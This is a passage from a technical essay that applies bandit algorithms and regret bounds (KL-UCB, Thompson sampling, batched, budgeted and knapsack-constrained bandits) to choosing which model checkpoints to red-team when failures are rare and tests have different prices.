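So far, each result has been available before the policy chooses the next test. But results often arrive in batches, because an automated system may run hundreds of tests at once and human red-teamers work side by side. KL-UCB, applied literally, would send a whole batch to one checkpoint, because the indices don't change until results come in. Thompson sampling can draw separately for each test. With the probabilities above, a batch of 100 would contain about 69 tests on B, 26 on A and 5 on C.

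Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that batching does not change the long-run regret of one version of Thompson sampling, as long as the batches grow more slowly than exponentially. They also proposed setting the next batch size to 1 divided by the second-highest probability of selection, rounded down. If that probability is 26%, the next batch has only three tests, and if it is 1%, the batch has 100. Under this rule, the number of batches grows only like ln T.

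These results apply to a version that uses normal distributions with a variance of 1, an assumption that greatly increases regret when failures are rare. Its regret coefficient is 2 divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms. For A alone that is 1,000 failures per unit of ln T, compared with 5.3 in the Lai and Robbins bound. In Kalkanlı and Özgür's simulation, the adaptive rule greatly reduced the number of batches without increasing regret, but the two arms succeeded 90% and 10% of the time, so it did not test rare failures. A developer would want to use Beta distributions, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

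*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a constant times ln T batches are enough for regret of the same order as testing one at a time. It also cites a proof by Gao and colleagues that the number of batches must grow at least like ln T/ln(ln T). That requirement applies when failure rates may be closer together for larger T. If the rates are fixed, fewer batches can be enough. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) reaches the exact logarithmic coefficient in a small number of rounds, whereas earlier batched policies had only the right order of growth. According to Kalkanlı and Özgür, that policy works for two arms and needs a constant number of batches on average.

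*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that two batches are too few to reach the bound. The tester has to fix the size of the first batch before seeing any results, but the right size depends on the failure rates. If the second batch uses up the budget, the tester can't make up for choosing the wrong size.

### When the best checkpoint starts badly

The policies above minimise average regret, but a low average can still include a few disastrous runs (section 2). Fan and Glynn (2023) proved in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that policies tuned to the Lai and Robbins bound cannot avoid such runs, and worked out how likely they are.

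Two kinds of bad luck could make a policy spend most of its tests on the wrong checkpoint. An inferior checkpoint could look better than it is, but this would have to last through a number of tests proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially in T. Alternatively, the best checkpoint could look worse than it is. The policy then tests it only about as often as it tests any inferior checkpoint, a multiple of ln T times, so a much shorter streak of misleading results is enough, and the probability of that streak falls only as a power of T. Fan and Glynn confirmed that large losses arise in this second way. In runs with very high regret, the estimates for the inferior arms are almost always close to their true values.

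They describe the risk with a tail exponent. An exponent of −2 means that the chance of more than x tests on inferior checkpoints falls roughly like 1/x², once x is large. For KL-UCB with yes-or-no results, if the highest failure rate is p_1 and the second-highest is p_2, the exponent is

−ln(1 − p_1) / ln(1 − p_2)

When failures are rare, this is close to −p_1/p_2.

Considering A and C alone shows where the formula comes from. If A produces no failures in its first n tests, its index is about ln t/n. C's index settles near 0.002 in the long run, so the policy can neglect A until test T if n reaches about ln T/0.002. Since A fails at a rate of 0.004, the probability of that many safe results in a row is about e^(−0.004 × n), or 1/T². A could also be neglected after producing a few failures, but fewer than expected. Fan and Glynn's formula uses the most likely of these possibilities, which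 for independent yes-or-no results is a run with no failures.

| Highest and second-highest rates | Tail exponent | Effect of a tenfold larger x on the probability | Largest possible loss in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.002 (A and C) | −2.00 | 100 times smaller | 20 failures |
| 0.006 and 0.004 (B and A) | −1.50 | 32 times smaller | 20 failures |
| 0.006 and 0.0059 | −1.02 | 10 times smaller | 1 failure |

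The exponent is closest to −1 when the rates are almost equal, but each misplaced test then adds very little regret. With a fixed budget, a moderate gap like the one between B and A is more worrying. When all three checkpoints are available, B and A determine the tail, because C would get most of the tests only if both B and A started badly, and the exponent for that is about −5.

The exponent shows how fast the risk falls in the long run, but it can understate the risk for a small budget. With T = 10,000 and only A and C, the argument above would require about 4,600 safe results in a row on A, which has a probability of one in 100 million. But after 8,000 tests C's index is still near 0.005, well above its true rate of 0.002, so about 1,860 safe results in a row would be enough for A to fall behind. The probability of such a run is about one in 1,700. If that happened, the developer would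 miss 16 of the 40 failures expected from A.

Ordinary simulations can easily miss this risk. Garivier and Cappé, who used 50,000 simulations, had already noticed that regret varies widely from run to run, and found that 1,000 or fewer tended to make risky policies look better than they were.

Newer policies have the same problem. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) studies ReMax, which chooses the mixture of arms with the highest expected value for the best of M imagined draws. ReMax reaches the Lai and Robbins coefficient when rewards are normally distributed, M = 2 and no two arms are equally good. The largest term in its guarantee for finite T comes from the time it needs to recover after underestimating the best arm. In the paper's experiments, a severe underestimate could leave that arm untested for a long time.

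### Why yes-or-no results are safer than continuous ones

Fan and Glynn showed that for normally distributed rewards, and for most other continuous ones, the tail exponent of the regret is −1 however large the gap between the arms. This is the heaviest tail a policy with logarithmic regret can have. Average squared regret then grows roughly in proportion to T, even though average regret grows only like ln T.

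The difference comes from how bad the early results can be. A normally distributed reward can be arbitrarily low, and a bad enough start is almost as unlikely for a second-best arm as for the best one, so it is weak evidence about which of the two produced it. With yes-or-no results, the worst possible start is an unbroken run of zeros, and each additional zero is still evidence against the higher failure rate. A thousand safe tests in a row have a probability of about 13.5% at a failure rate of 0.002 but only 1.8% at 0.004.

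A developer who replaces yes-or-no labels with a classifier's continuous harm score may therefore gain information from each test but get a heavier tail. Fan and Glynn's result covers a policy tuned to a continuous family of distributions, including scores between 0 and 1, as long as the lowest possible score has zero probability. If many harm scores were exactly zero, the results would be more like yes-or-no labels.

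### Wrong distributions and clustered failures

All of this assumes that the policy uses the right model of the results. If it doesn't, expected regret may no longer be logarithmic. Fan and Glynn's simplest example is a version of KL-UCB for normally distributed rewards that assumes too small a variance. The tail exponent becomes minus the ratio of the assumed variance to the true variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed value, the exponent is −0.5, and expected regret grows at least roughly like the square root of T.

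Yes-or-no results cannot have this problem, because the failure rate also fixes the variance, but they can still depend on one another. Fan and Glynn considered a best arm that pays off 80% of the time overall and a second-best arm that pays off 70% of the time. When successive results are independent, the exponent is −1.34. In another of their cases, the best arm's chance of a payoff is 85% after a payoff and 60% after a zero. Its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.76, and average regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.24.

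Follow-up attempts on a successful prompt create this kind of dependence. Suppose A's overall failure rate stays at 0.004, but half of its failures are immediately followed by another. The chance of a failure after a safe result is then only about 0.002, so long runs of safe results become much more likely. Fan and Glynn's formula for dependent results, applied to A and C, gives an exponent of about −1 or closer to zero, instead of −2. If three-quarters of the failures are followed by another, the exponent is −0.5 or closer to zero, and the policy's expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T.

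A developer can reduce this dependence by choosing prompts at random and keeping follow-up attempts out of the counts that the policy uses.

### Exploring more than the bound requires

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to make the policy slower to rule out a failure rate. In effect, they replace ln t in the KL-UCB threshold with (1 + b) × ln t, where b is a positive number that the tester chooses. With b = 0.5, A's index after 4 failures in 1,000 tests rises from 0.018 to 0.023. A checkpoint with few early failures therefore gets more tests before the policy begins to test it only rarely.

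This multiplies both the tail exponent and the long-run regret coefficient by 1 + b. Fan and Glynn proved that no policy can get the lighter tail with a smaller increase in the regret coefficient. If a policy's tail exponent is −(1 + b) or lower for every possible set of rates, its expected number of tests on each inferior checkpoint must, in the limit, be at least (1 + b) times the Lai and Robbins minimum.

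For the three checkpoints, b = 1 would change the exponent from −1.5 to −3 and the coefficient from 7.5 to 15 failures per unit of ln T. At a budget of 10,000, however, regret increases much less than the coefficient suggests. The earlier calculation, which leaves out luck, now gives about 4,900 tests on B, 3,100 on A and 2,000 on C. The regret is about 14 failures, compared with 12 for ordinary KL-UCB. The lighter tail seems worth two extra missed failures.

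Extra exploration also protects against moderate dependence between results, but the tester has to guess how much is needed. In one set of simulations with correlated, normally distributed rewards, Fan and Glynn set 1 + b from the known strength of the correlation and got the exponent they aimed for, about −1.1. The strongest correlation they tried required almost three times the usual exploration. For A, where three-quarters of failures are followed by another, b would have to be at least about 1 for expected regret to be logarithmic again.

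## What changes when each test has a known price?

Prices can change which checkpoint is best. B was best when every test cost 1, but A has the highest yield at the original prices, where a test on B costs twice as much as one on A or C. The logarithmic lower bound still holds, but its form depends on the spending rule. A developer may have a single budget to spend in any order until it runs out, or an allowance that grows with each test and can never be overdrawn. Someone who knew the failure rates would test only A with a single budget, but might do better with an allowance by alternating between a cheap checkpoint and an expensive one.

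### A single purse

A checkpoint's break-even rate, c_i × r*, is the failure rate at which its yield would equal A's. It is 0.008 for B, because a test on B costs as much as two tests on A, and 0.004 for C. To dismiss B, the developer only has to rule out failure rates above 0.008.

The definition of a uniformly fast policy stays the same, with the budget in place of the number of tests. Any such policy satisfies

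regret / ln(budget) ≥ sum over lower-yield checkpoints of (c_i × r* − p_i) / kl(p_i, c_i × r*) in the limit as the budget grows

This is Lai and Robbins's formula with the break-even rate in place of the highest failure rate. If every price is 1, the two are the same. For the example, it gives:

| Checkpoint | Break-even rate | Failures lost per test | Tests per unit of ln(budget) | Money per unit of ln(budget) | Failures lost per unit of ln(budget) |
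|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.008 | 0.002 | 3,620 | 7,250 | 7.2 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.002 | 1,620 | 1,620 | 3.2 |

The coefficient is about 10.5 failures per unit of ln(budget), compared with 7.5 when all tests cost the same. Each test on B or C loses the same amount, but B needs more than twice as many tests because 6 failures in a thousand are harder to distinguish from 8 than 2 are from 4.

As before, the formula applies to very large budgets. At 10,000 units it gives a regret of 97 failures, but spending everything on C, the worst choice, would lose only 20. The required spending on B and C exceeds the whole budget until the budget reaches about 102,000 units.

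### Why a random number of tests does not matter

The earlier proof fixed the number of tests, T. When the budget is a sum of money, the number of tests depends on the results, because the results determine which checkpoints the policy tests, and prices differ between checkpoints. The developer can afford 10,000 tests on A alone or 5,000 on B alone.

The proof needs two changes. Suppose B's failure rate were 0.0081, just above its break-even rate, instead of 0.006. We compare the record of tests at the true rates with the record at the altered rates, where each record now ends when the money runs out. Each test on B still supplies kl(0.006, 0.0081) of evidence on average, and the policy decides whether to run it before seeing its result. The average evidence in the record is therefore the expected number of tests on B, n_B, times kl(0.006, 0.0081), even though the record's length varies.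 Since the record can hold at most 10,000 tests here, one could also fill any unused places with blanks and apply the fixed-length argument.

The other change is to pick a random unit of money, instead of a random test as in the earlier proof, and check whether the developer spent it on B. At the true rates, the probability that it was spent on B is 2 × n_B divided by the budget, which must tend to zero. At the altered rates, B has the highest yield, so a uniformly fast policy must spend nearly all the money on it. The rest of the proof is unchanged. In the limit, n_B must be at least 3,320 per unit of ln(budget). Lowering 0.0081 towards 0.008 raises this bound to the 3,620 in the table.

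It also makes no difference whether the logarithm is of the budget or of the number of tests. A budget of B units always buys between B/2 and B tests, so the two logarithms differ by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, however large the budget is. Watanabe, Komiyama and colleagues use the same idea for random prices in *KL-UCB-Based Policy for Budgeted Multi-Armed Bandits with Stochastic Action Costs* (2017). They prove their bounds for a fixed number of rounds, then convert them to a fixed budget, which changes only terms smaller than the logarithm.

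Other published bounds are close to this one but not identical. In *Budget-Constrained Bandits over General Cost and Reward Distributions*, Cayci, Eryilmaz and Srikant (2020) prove a lower bound for a very general class of prices and rewards, but their bound has an extra factor of one half. For known prices, it gives a coefficient of 5.2, while the argument above gives 10.5.

*Bandits with Budgets* (Combes, Jiang and Srikant, 2015) proves lower bounds and gives optimal algorithms for a related problem in online advertising. *Online advertisements and multi-armed bandits* (Jiang, 2015) describes an ad exchange that chooses which advertisement to show, with payment per display or per click. For fixed budgets, the lower bounds apply to every "uniformly good" algorithm, and a variant of KL-UCB called B-KL-UCB reaches them. Applying advertising results to red-teaming requires checking whether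 each arm has its own budget or all arms share one. An earlier model in *Bandits with budgets* (Jiang and Srikant, 2013) gave each arm its own budget, which limited how often a player could choose that arm, whereas a developer with a single budget can move money freely between checkpoints.

### Tests that are too expensive to learn about

Raising the price of a test raises the break-even rate, and a higher rate is easier to rule out. The table keeps B's failure rate at 0.006 and changes only the price of testing B.

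| Price of a test on B | Break-even rate | Tests per unit of ln(budget) | Money per unit of ln(budget) | Failures lost per unit of ln(budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 3,620 | 7,250 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 540 | 1,610 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 43 | 430 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 210 | 0.8 |
| 250 or more | 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 250, B would have to fail on every test to match A's yield, and above 250 it could not match it at all. At these prices, no failure rate makes B the best checkpoint, so the altered case in the proof does not exist and the bound requires no tests on B. The bound also required no tests on C in the equal-price problem when the developer knew in advance that C's rate was too low to matter. Here the developer needs no advance knowledge of B's failure rate, only B's price and a good estimate of A's yield. A good policy gets that estimate anyway because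 it tests A most of the time.

The threshold is 1/r*, so it rises as failures on the best checkpoint become rarer. If A failed only four times in 10,000, a test on B would have to cost 2,500 units to reach the threshold.

A price ratio of 250 is plausible when one of the options involves people. If a unit is 20 cents, Anthropic's list price for 5,000 tokens of output, 250 units is $50, which buys little of a specialist's time. But an expert who spends an afternoon on a checkpoint makes many attempts and may find several failures, or one that no automated prompt would have produced. The exemption applies only to single yes-or-no tests in which all failures count equally, so it is a poor argument for never hiring the expert.

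### Dividing the index by the price

An index policy still computes the highest plausible failure rate for each checkpoint, but now divides it by the price of a test and tests the checkpoint with the highest result. Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits*, proposed such a policy, fractional KUBE, which uses a Hoeffding-type upper bound. The KL-UCB bound is the better choice when failures are rare.

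After 1,000 tests on each checkpoint, with failures occurring at exactly the true rates, the KL-UCB indices were 0.018 for A, 0.022 for B and 0.014 for C. Dividing by price halves B's index to 0.011 and leaves the other two unchanged. The policy tests A next, and it would choose C before B, although B has the higher yield. Halving B's index also halves its margin for uncertainty, which makes sense because the 1,000 tests on B have already cost twice as much as those on C.

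We can repeat the earlier rough calculation, which assumes that failures arrive exactly on schedule, with a budget of 10,000. The price-adjusted index would run about 4,700 tests on A, 1,600 on B and 2,100 on C, for a regret of a little over 7 failures. Ordinary KL-UCB, which ignores prices, would run about 3,450 tests on B and have a regret of about 9. Running an equal number of tests on each gives a regret of 10. The adjustment therefore saves only about two failures at this budget, but it saves more as the budget grows, because a policy that ignores prices eventually settles on B and then loses one failure for every 1,000 units it spends.

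Watanabe and colleagues compared several price-aware policies in simulations with random prices. In one scenario, five arms succeeded between 2% and 8% of the time, and the budget was 10,000 times the highest possible price of a test. A Hoeffding-type index divided by the estimated price had an average regret of 180, while a tuned policy based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence had 51. When the success rates were between 40% and 60%, the index did better, with a regret of 82 against 116 for the tuned policy. Red-teaming resembles the first scenario, although its failure rates are usually even lower. Watanabe and colleagues also ran a simulation based on advertising data, in which they multiplied the click rates by 100 because real ones are so small. The tuned policy again did best.

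Money left over at the end has little effect as long as each test is cheap compared with the budget. Watanabe and colleagues state a theorem that if no test costs more than 1, the regret computed from yields differs from the true regret by at most twice the highest yield. The example meets this condition if we count money in units of 2, and the difference is then at most 0.016 failures.

Leftover money matters more if single tests are expensive. If the best checkpoint cost 300 units per test, a budget of 10,000 would buy 33 tests and leave 100 units, enough for 100 tests on a checkpoint that costs 1. Finding the best use of the whole budget is a knapsack problem, like packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Tran-Thanh and colleagues also give a full version of KUBE, which uses the current estimates to work out the best set of tests before each choice. The extra gain from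 using the leftover money well does not grow with the budget, so it does not affect the coefficient of the logarithm.

### A cap on average cost

Some developers can't spend their budget as they like. A laboratory might reserve a fixed amount of computing for each test slot, let the team save what it does not use, and forbid it to borrow from later slots. Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis (2015) studied this rule in *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint*. They required the average price of the tests so far to stay at or below a cap after every test, in every possible run. An earlier version of the problem required this only in the long run.

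With a cap of 1.5, the developer cannot start with B, because the average cost would be 2. One test on A saves 0.5, which covers the extra 0.5 for one test on B. The developer can afford any number of tests if their average cost stays within the cap, so the number of tests now limits what the developer can find. Regret therefore compares the policy with an informed tester after the same number of tests, n.

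The informed tester has to choose the share of tests that goes to each checkpoint, x_A, x_B and x_C. The best shares solve a linear program, which is a problem with a linear objective and linear limits:

maximise 0.004 × x_A + 0.006 × x_B + 0.002 × x_C

subject to x_A + x_B + x_C = 1 and x_A + 2 × x_B + x_C ≤ 1.5, with no share below zero

The best plan is to test A and B equally often and never test C. This finds 0.005 failures per test. Testing only A would find 0.004 and leave a third of the allowance unspent. Testing only B would find 0.006 but exceed the allowance.

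Every linear program has a dual, which puts a value on each limit. Here, a test slot and a unit of money are each worth 0.002 failures. A test on A uses one of each, worth 0.004 in total, and finds 0.004 failures. A test on B uses resources worth 0.006 and finds 0.006 failures. A test on C uses resources worth 0.004 but finds only 0.002 failures, a loss of 0.002.

Burnetas and colleagues use these values to split regret into two parts:

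regret = sum over checkpoints of (value of the resources one test uses − p_i) × n_i + value of money × expected money left unspent

The second part is new. A developer who tests only A never chooses a losing checkpoint, but leaves 0.5 units unspent after each test. At 0.002 failures per unit, the developer finds 0.001 fewer failures per test, which is the difference between 0.005 and 0.004. A good policy must avoid C and leave little of the budget unspent.

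### The bound under a cap

Burnetas and colleagues call a policy feasible if it never exceeds the cap. A feasible uniformly fast policy also meets the earlier limit on how fast regret may grow. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound for all such policies. For yes-or-no results, it is

regret / ln n ≥ sum of (break-even rate − p_i) / kl(p_i, break-even rate) in the limit as n grows

A checkpoint's break-even rate is now the value of one slot plus the price of testing it times the value of one unit of money. The sum includes only checkpoints that are in no optimal mixture but would be in one if their own failure rate were high enough.

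In the example, only C contributes. Its break-even rate is 0.004, so it needs 1,620 tests per unit of ln n, and the coefficient is 0.002/kl(0.002, 0.004), or about 3.2. The bound with a single purse has the same form, but the number of tests is unlimited, so a slot has no value and a unit of money is worth r*. The break-even rate is then c_i × r*.

A and B add nothing to the coefficient because the best plan already tests each of them half the time. The developer learns their failure rates by following that plan. With the single budget, every test on B added regret, and B accounted for more than two-thirds of the coefficient.

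The coefficient is the same for any cap between 1 and 2. A cap of 1.4 changes the mixture to three tests on A for every two on B, but a slot and a unit of money are still worth 0.002 failures each. At a cap of 2 or more, the limit on money no longer matters. B becomes the only checkpoint worth testing, A becomes inferior, like C, and the coefficient rises to 7.5, its value in the equal-price problem. With a looser cap, testing finds more failures, but the unavoidable loss from learning is larger.

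The proof follows Lai and Robbins's argument. It compares the true rates with a case in which C's rate is slightly above 0.004 and C belongs to the only optimal mixture. The unspent-money term can't be negative, so leaving it out only weakens the bound. A policy that reaches the bound must therefore keep its expected unspent money small compared with ln n.

### Testing in blocks

Even a tester who knew all the rates could not just choose between A and B at random. The shares would be right on average, but an early run of tests on B would break the cap. Burnetas and colleagues avoid this by grouping tests into short blocks that are always affordable. Each block contains either one test that costs no more than the cap, or a fixed combination of tests on a cheap checkpoint and an expensive one, with the cheap tests first.

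With the cap at 1.5, four blocks are possible after the initial one: A alone, C alone, A then B, and C then B. If the cap were 1.4, the block for A and B would be three tests on A followed by two on B. The differences between the prices and the cap must be rational so that a block of whole tests can balance exactly.

The policy begins with a block that tests every checkpoint at least once. Before each later block, it

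1. estimates the failure rates and finds the best mixture at those estimates;
2. computes the highest plausible rate for each checkpoint, using the logarithm of the number of tests so far as the threshold, as in KL-UCB;
3. asks, for each checkpoint, how many failures per test the best mixture would find if that checkpoint alone had its highest plausible rate;
4. runs the block that belongs to the highest of these values.

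If no checkpoint could improve on the current mixture even at its highest plausible rate, the policy repeats that mixture. As a safeguard, the 2015 version also limits the first step to blocks that the policy has already used for a minimum share of the time.

*Optimal Data Driven Resource Allocation under Multi-Armed Bandit Observations* (Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis, 2018) describes its simpler version this way. In the earlier example, after 1,000 tests on each checkpoint, the policy considers a higher rate for each checkpoint in turn, with the others at their estimates. If A's rate were 0.018, the best plan would be to test only A and find 0.018 failures per test. If B's rate were 0.022, it would be to alternate between A and B and find (0.004 + 0.022)/2, or 0.013. If C's rate were 0.014, it would be to test only C and find 0.014. The value for A is the highest, so the policy runs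 one test on A. As the estimates improve, these optimistic values get closer to the true ones, and the policy alternates between A and B most of the time.

Burnetas and colleagues proved in 2015 that their policy reaches the lower bound under three conditions:

- If no change in a checkpoint's own rate could bring it into the best mixture, the evidence needed to rule that out must become infinite as the tolerance shrinks, so that the policy does not keep testing it.
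- The probability that an estimate based on t tests is wrong by more than any fixed amount must fall faster than 1/t.
- The probability that the optimistic value of an optimal mixture has fallen clearly below its true value at any point up to t must also fall faster than 1/t.

The third condition guards against the bad start that, in rare runs, led KL-UCB to test the best checkpoint too little, but only enough to keep average regret logarithmic.

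The lower bound holds for a broad class of distributions, but the 2015 paper works out the policy only for normally distributed results with known variances, which excludes yes-or-no tests. The 2018 paper adds normal results with unknown variances and any distribution with a finite number of possible outcomes, including yes-or-no results and severity scores from 0 to 4. It also covers several allowances at once, such as one for computing and one for staff hours, as long as each is refilled at a constant rate. The best mixture can then contain up to one more checkpoint than there are allowances.

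### Random prices

So far, each test has had a known, fixed price. If prices vary from run to run, as they do for agents, the number of tests a budget buys is random even if the developer tests only one checkpoint.

This does not by itself rule out logarithmic regret. Cayci and colleagues show that always testing the checkpoint with the highest yield comes within a constant of the best possible policy for any budget. They also prove that logarithmic regret is possible if, for some power slightly above 2, the average of the price raised to that power is finite. A limit on the number of steps guarantees this. Without a limit, a few enormous runs could distort the estimated price. To handle such cases, they split the tests into groups, estimate the yield in each group, and take the median. This method protects against outliers, but the constant in its regret guarantee is much larger.

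If the average prices are unknown, the developer has to learn them too, which raises the lower bound. B might be the best checkpoint because it fails more often than it seems to, costs less than it seems to, or a little of both. Watanabe and colleagues replace kl(p_i, c_i × r*) with the smallest total evidence against any combination of failure rate and price that would make the checkpoint best. Their policy reaches the resulting bound when results and prices each take only two values.

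The increase is small when failures are rare. Suppose each run costs either nothing or 10 units, with averages of 1 for A and C and 2 for B. Prices between 0 and 10 with those averages cannot vary more than this. Under Watanabe and colleagues' formula, the coefficient rises only from 10.5 to about 10.8, because a test gives much more information about its average price than about a failure rate of a few per thousand.

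Cayci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. For normally distributed prices and results, the relevant variance is that of the result minus r* times the price. When r* is 0.004, variation in price contributes very little. If unsafe runs also tend to be longer, some of the variation cancels out.

A policy can still perform badly if it treats an estimated price as exact. In one of Watanabe and colleagues' simulations, a simple index sometimes overestimated the cost of the best arm early and took many rounds to recover. A small fraction of such runs caused much of its regret. In red-teaming, a few unusually long test runs on A could have the same effect. A developer could reduce this risk by first measuring prices on a batch of ordinary prompts.

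### Several budgets at once

A red-teaming project may run out of money, specialist hours or days of access. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model for such problems. Every choice uses up some of each resource, and the process ends when any one runs out. Unlike the allowances above, the resources are never refilled.

When money is the only limit, the best plan is to test a single checkpoint. Adding a deadline can make a mixture better. Suppose the developer has 10,000 units of money and time for 6,667 tests, so the average budget per test is again 1.5 units. Testing only A would use all the time and find about 27 failures, while testing only B would use all the money and find 30. An equal mixture would use up both and find 33. A mixture can even find twice as many failures as any single checkpoint, for example when one checkpoint needs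 only computing and another needs only specialist hours, so that testing either one alone would leave half the resources unused.

The known guarantees are weaker when each test has a price. In the worst case, regret grows like the square root of the budget when all the resources grow in proportion. *Advances in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) proves a logarithmic bound for problems with a single optimal arm and only one limited resource besides time. With known, fixed prices, the result extends to several resources. The ordinary bound grows with the inverse of the gap, but this one grows with the inverse square of a similar quantity, so halving a small gap multiplies it by about four instead of two. The paper also shows that this dependence is the best possible.

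Sankararaman and Slivkins also argue, from a general lower bound, that logarithmic regret essentially requires a single best arm. But Burnetas and colleagues achieve logarithmic regret when the optimum is a mixture of A and B, in a model where the developer knows the prices exactly and receives a steady allowance. Whether a mixture rules out logarithmic regret therefore seems to depend on how the resources arrive and how predictable they are.

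Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, also obtained logarithmic bounds, including some for mixtures. According to Sankararaman and Slivkins, the mixture bounds grow like K^K divided by the sixth power of a gap. With three arms and a gap of 0.002, this factor is about 4 × 10^17, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for any real budget. Flajolet and Jaillet also showed that if the amounts used are random, regret of order √T compared with the best adaptive policy is broadly unavoidable. A developer with a deadline and agents whose runs vary in length therefore can't count on logarithmic regret.

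### Ties in the linear program

With the cap at 1.5, suppose C's failure rate were exactly 0.004. C would be as good a partner for B as A is, so tests on C would lose nothing and the coefficient would be zero. At 0.0039, C would be a slightly worse partner than A, and the coefficient would be nearly 80. As in the equal-price problem, such a large coefficient means little at a fixed budget, because each test on C would lose almost nothing.

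Another kind of tie occurs when the cap equals the price of a test. With a cap of exactly 1, no checkpoint costs less than the cap, so the developer can never save enough to pay for a test on B. The dual then no longer gives a unique value for a unit of money. Any value of at least 0.002 failures per unit is consistent with testing only A, and the apparent loss from a test on B depends on which value one picks. Burnetas and colleagues (2018) exclude this case by assuming that no price equals the cap. Sankararaman and Slivkins likewise assume that their linear program has only one optimal solution. A developer who is free to set the cap can avoid the problem by moving it slightly. With a cap of 1.01, the developer could pay for one test on B after every 99 tests on A, and the coefficient would again be 3.2.

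## Does the bound still say anything when failures are rare?

A model close to release may fail far less often than the three checkpoints in the example. If every failure rate falls to a tenth, the coefficient of the logarithm barely changes, but the developer needs ten times as many tests to learn as much. The logarithmic bound then describes only very large budgets. For smaller budgets, the developer needs other results, including a simple rule that applies before any failures have been seen.

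### Counting evidence in failures

The second term of kl(p, q) covers safe results. When both rates are small, ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is close to q − p, and the factor 1 − p in front of it is close to 1. So

kl(p, q) ≈ p × ln(p/q) + q − p

The exact value is higher than the approximation by about (q − p)²/2. For B, with a failure rate of 0.006 and a break-even rate of 0.008, the approximation gives 0.000274 and the exact formula gives 0.000276.

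The right-hand side is also the exact divergence between two Poisson distributions, which describe how many rare, independent events occur in a fixed period. Garivier and Cappé give it as the divergence to use in KL-UCB when rewards are Poisson counts. So a developer who learns only the number of failures in each batch of, say, 100 tests can still compute an index. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, derive the same approximation by letting the probability of a reward shrink while the number of tests grows in proportion.

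Now let x be a checkpoint's yield divided by the highest yield. The failures lost per test and the evidence per test are both proportional to the checkpoint's break-even rate, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

failures lost per unit of ln(budget) ≈ (1 − x) / (1 − x + x × ln x)

| Yield relative to A's | Failures lost per unit of ln(budget) | Failures seen on this checkpoint per unit of ln(budget) |
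|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (checkpoint C) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 (checkpoint B) | 7.3 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 174 |

The last column is the required number of tests multiplied by the failure rate. To dismiss B, the developer has to see about 22 failures on it for each unit of ln(budget), whether B fails six times in a thousand tests or six times in a million. But seeing those 22 failures takes about 3,620 tests in the example, and 36,500 if every rate is ten times lower.

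A checkpoint that never fails still costs one failure per unit of ln(budget). The developer must spend enough on it to have found one failure on A, because a smaller amount would be weak evidence that its yield is below A's. The price of a test affects the loss only through the relative yield, as long as the break-even rate is small. (For a test that costs 100 times as much as one on A, it is 0.4, and the approximation fails.)

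Under this scaling, a pool of prompts that triples every failure rate helps the developer about as much as tripling the budget.

### The budget at which the bound becomes informative

No policy can miss more failures than an informed tester would find. In the example, that tester expects to find 0.004 failures per unit of money, while the bound with prices is 10.5 × ln(budget). The bound formula exceeds the tester's expected total until the budget reaches about 27,000 units, or about 336,000 if every failure rate is ten times lower.

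| Highest yield, r* | Budget at which the formula equals all the failures available | Failures an informed tester expects at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 27,000 | 107 |
| 0.0004 | 336,000 | 134 |
| 0.00004 | 4.0 million | 161 |
| 0.000004 | 47 million | 186 |

These budgets are minimums. Spending everything on C, the worst choice, loses only half of the available failures. The formula gives a larger loss than that until the budget reaches about 57,500 units, or 711,000 with rates ten times lower. Above these budgets, the regret it gives soon becomes a small share of the available failures. In the original example, it is 145 out of 4,000 at a million units.

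The rise in the table's last column as failures get rarer is an artefact of the formula. Suppose every failure rate is ten times lower and the budget ten times larger. The developer could treat each batch of ten tests as one test, which would produce a failure about as often as a single test did before. Any policy for the original problem would then work here too, with nearly the same regret. Yet the formula's value rises from 97 to 121 because ln(budget) increases by 2.3.

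The theorem allows this because it concerns only the limit, where adding a constant to the logarithm makes no difference. We could equally well replace the budget in the formula with the number of failures it would find on A, which is 40 at 10,000 units, and the formula would then give 39 instead of 97. Both versions are correct in the limit, but neither is guaranteed to hold at 10,000 units.

### Nearly equal division at the start

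Garivier and colleagues also proved lower bounds for small T. They consider policies that are "smarter than the uniform strategy", which means that the best checkpoint gets at least an equal share of the tests on average, whatever the failure rates and whatever T is. They say that all the well-performing policies they could think of, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, satisfy their conditions. If tests cost the same and there are K checkpoints, such a policy must run at least this many tests on checkpoint i:

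n_i ≥ (T/K) × (1 − √(2 × T × kl(p_i, p*)))

The proof again compares the true rates with a case in which checkpoint i is slightly better than the best one. In that case the policy gives checkpoint i at least 1/K of the tests. Under the true rates, it can give checkpoint i a much smaller share only if tests on that checkpoint have provided enough evidence to tell the two cases apart, and early on they have not.

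While T is at most 1/(8 × kl(p_i, p*)), the square root is at most one half, so checkpoint i gets at least half an equal share. When B is the best checkpoint, this guarantees A at least a sixth of the tests until T reaches about 330, and C at least a sixth until T reaches about 70. Even 330 tests on B would produce only two failures on average, so the policy has had little to learn from. (For results with more than two outcomes, kl is replaced by Burnetas and Katehakis's smallest divergence, which Garivier and colleagues write as K_inf.)

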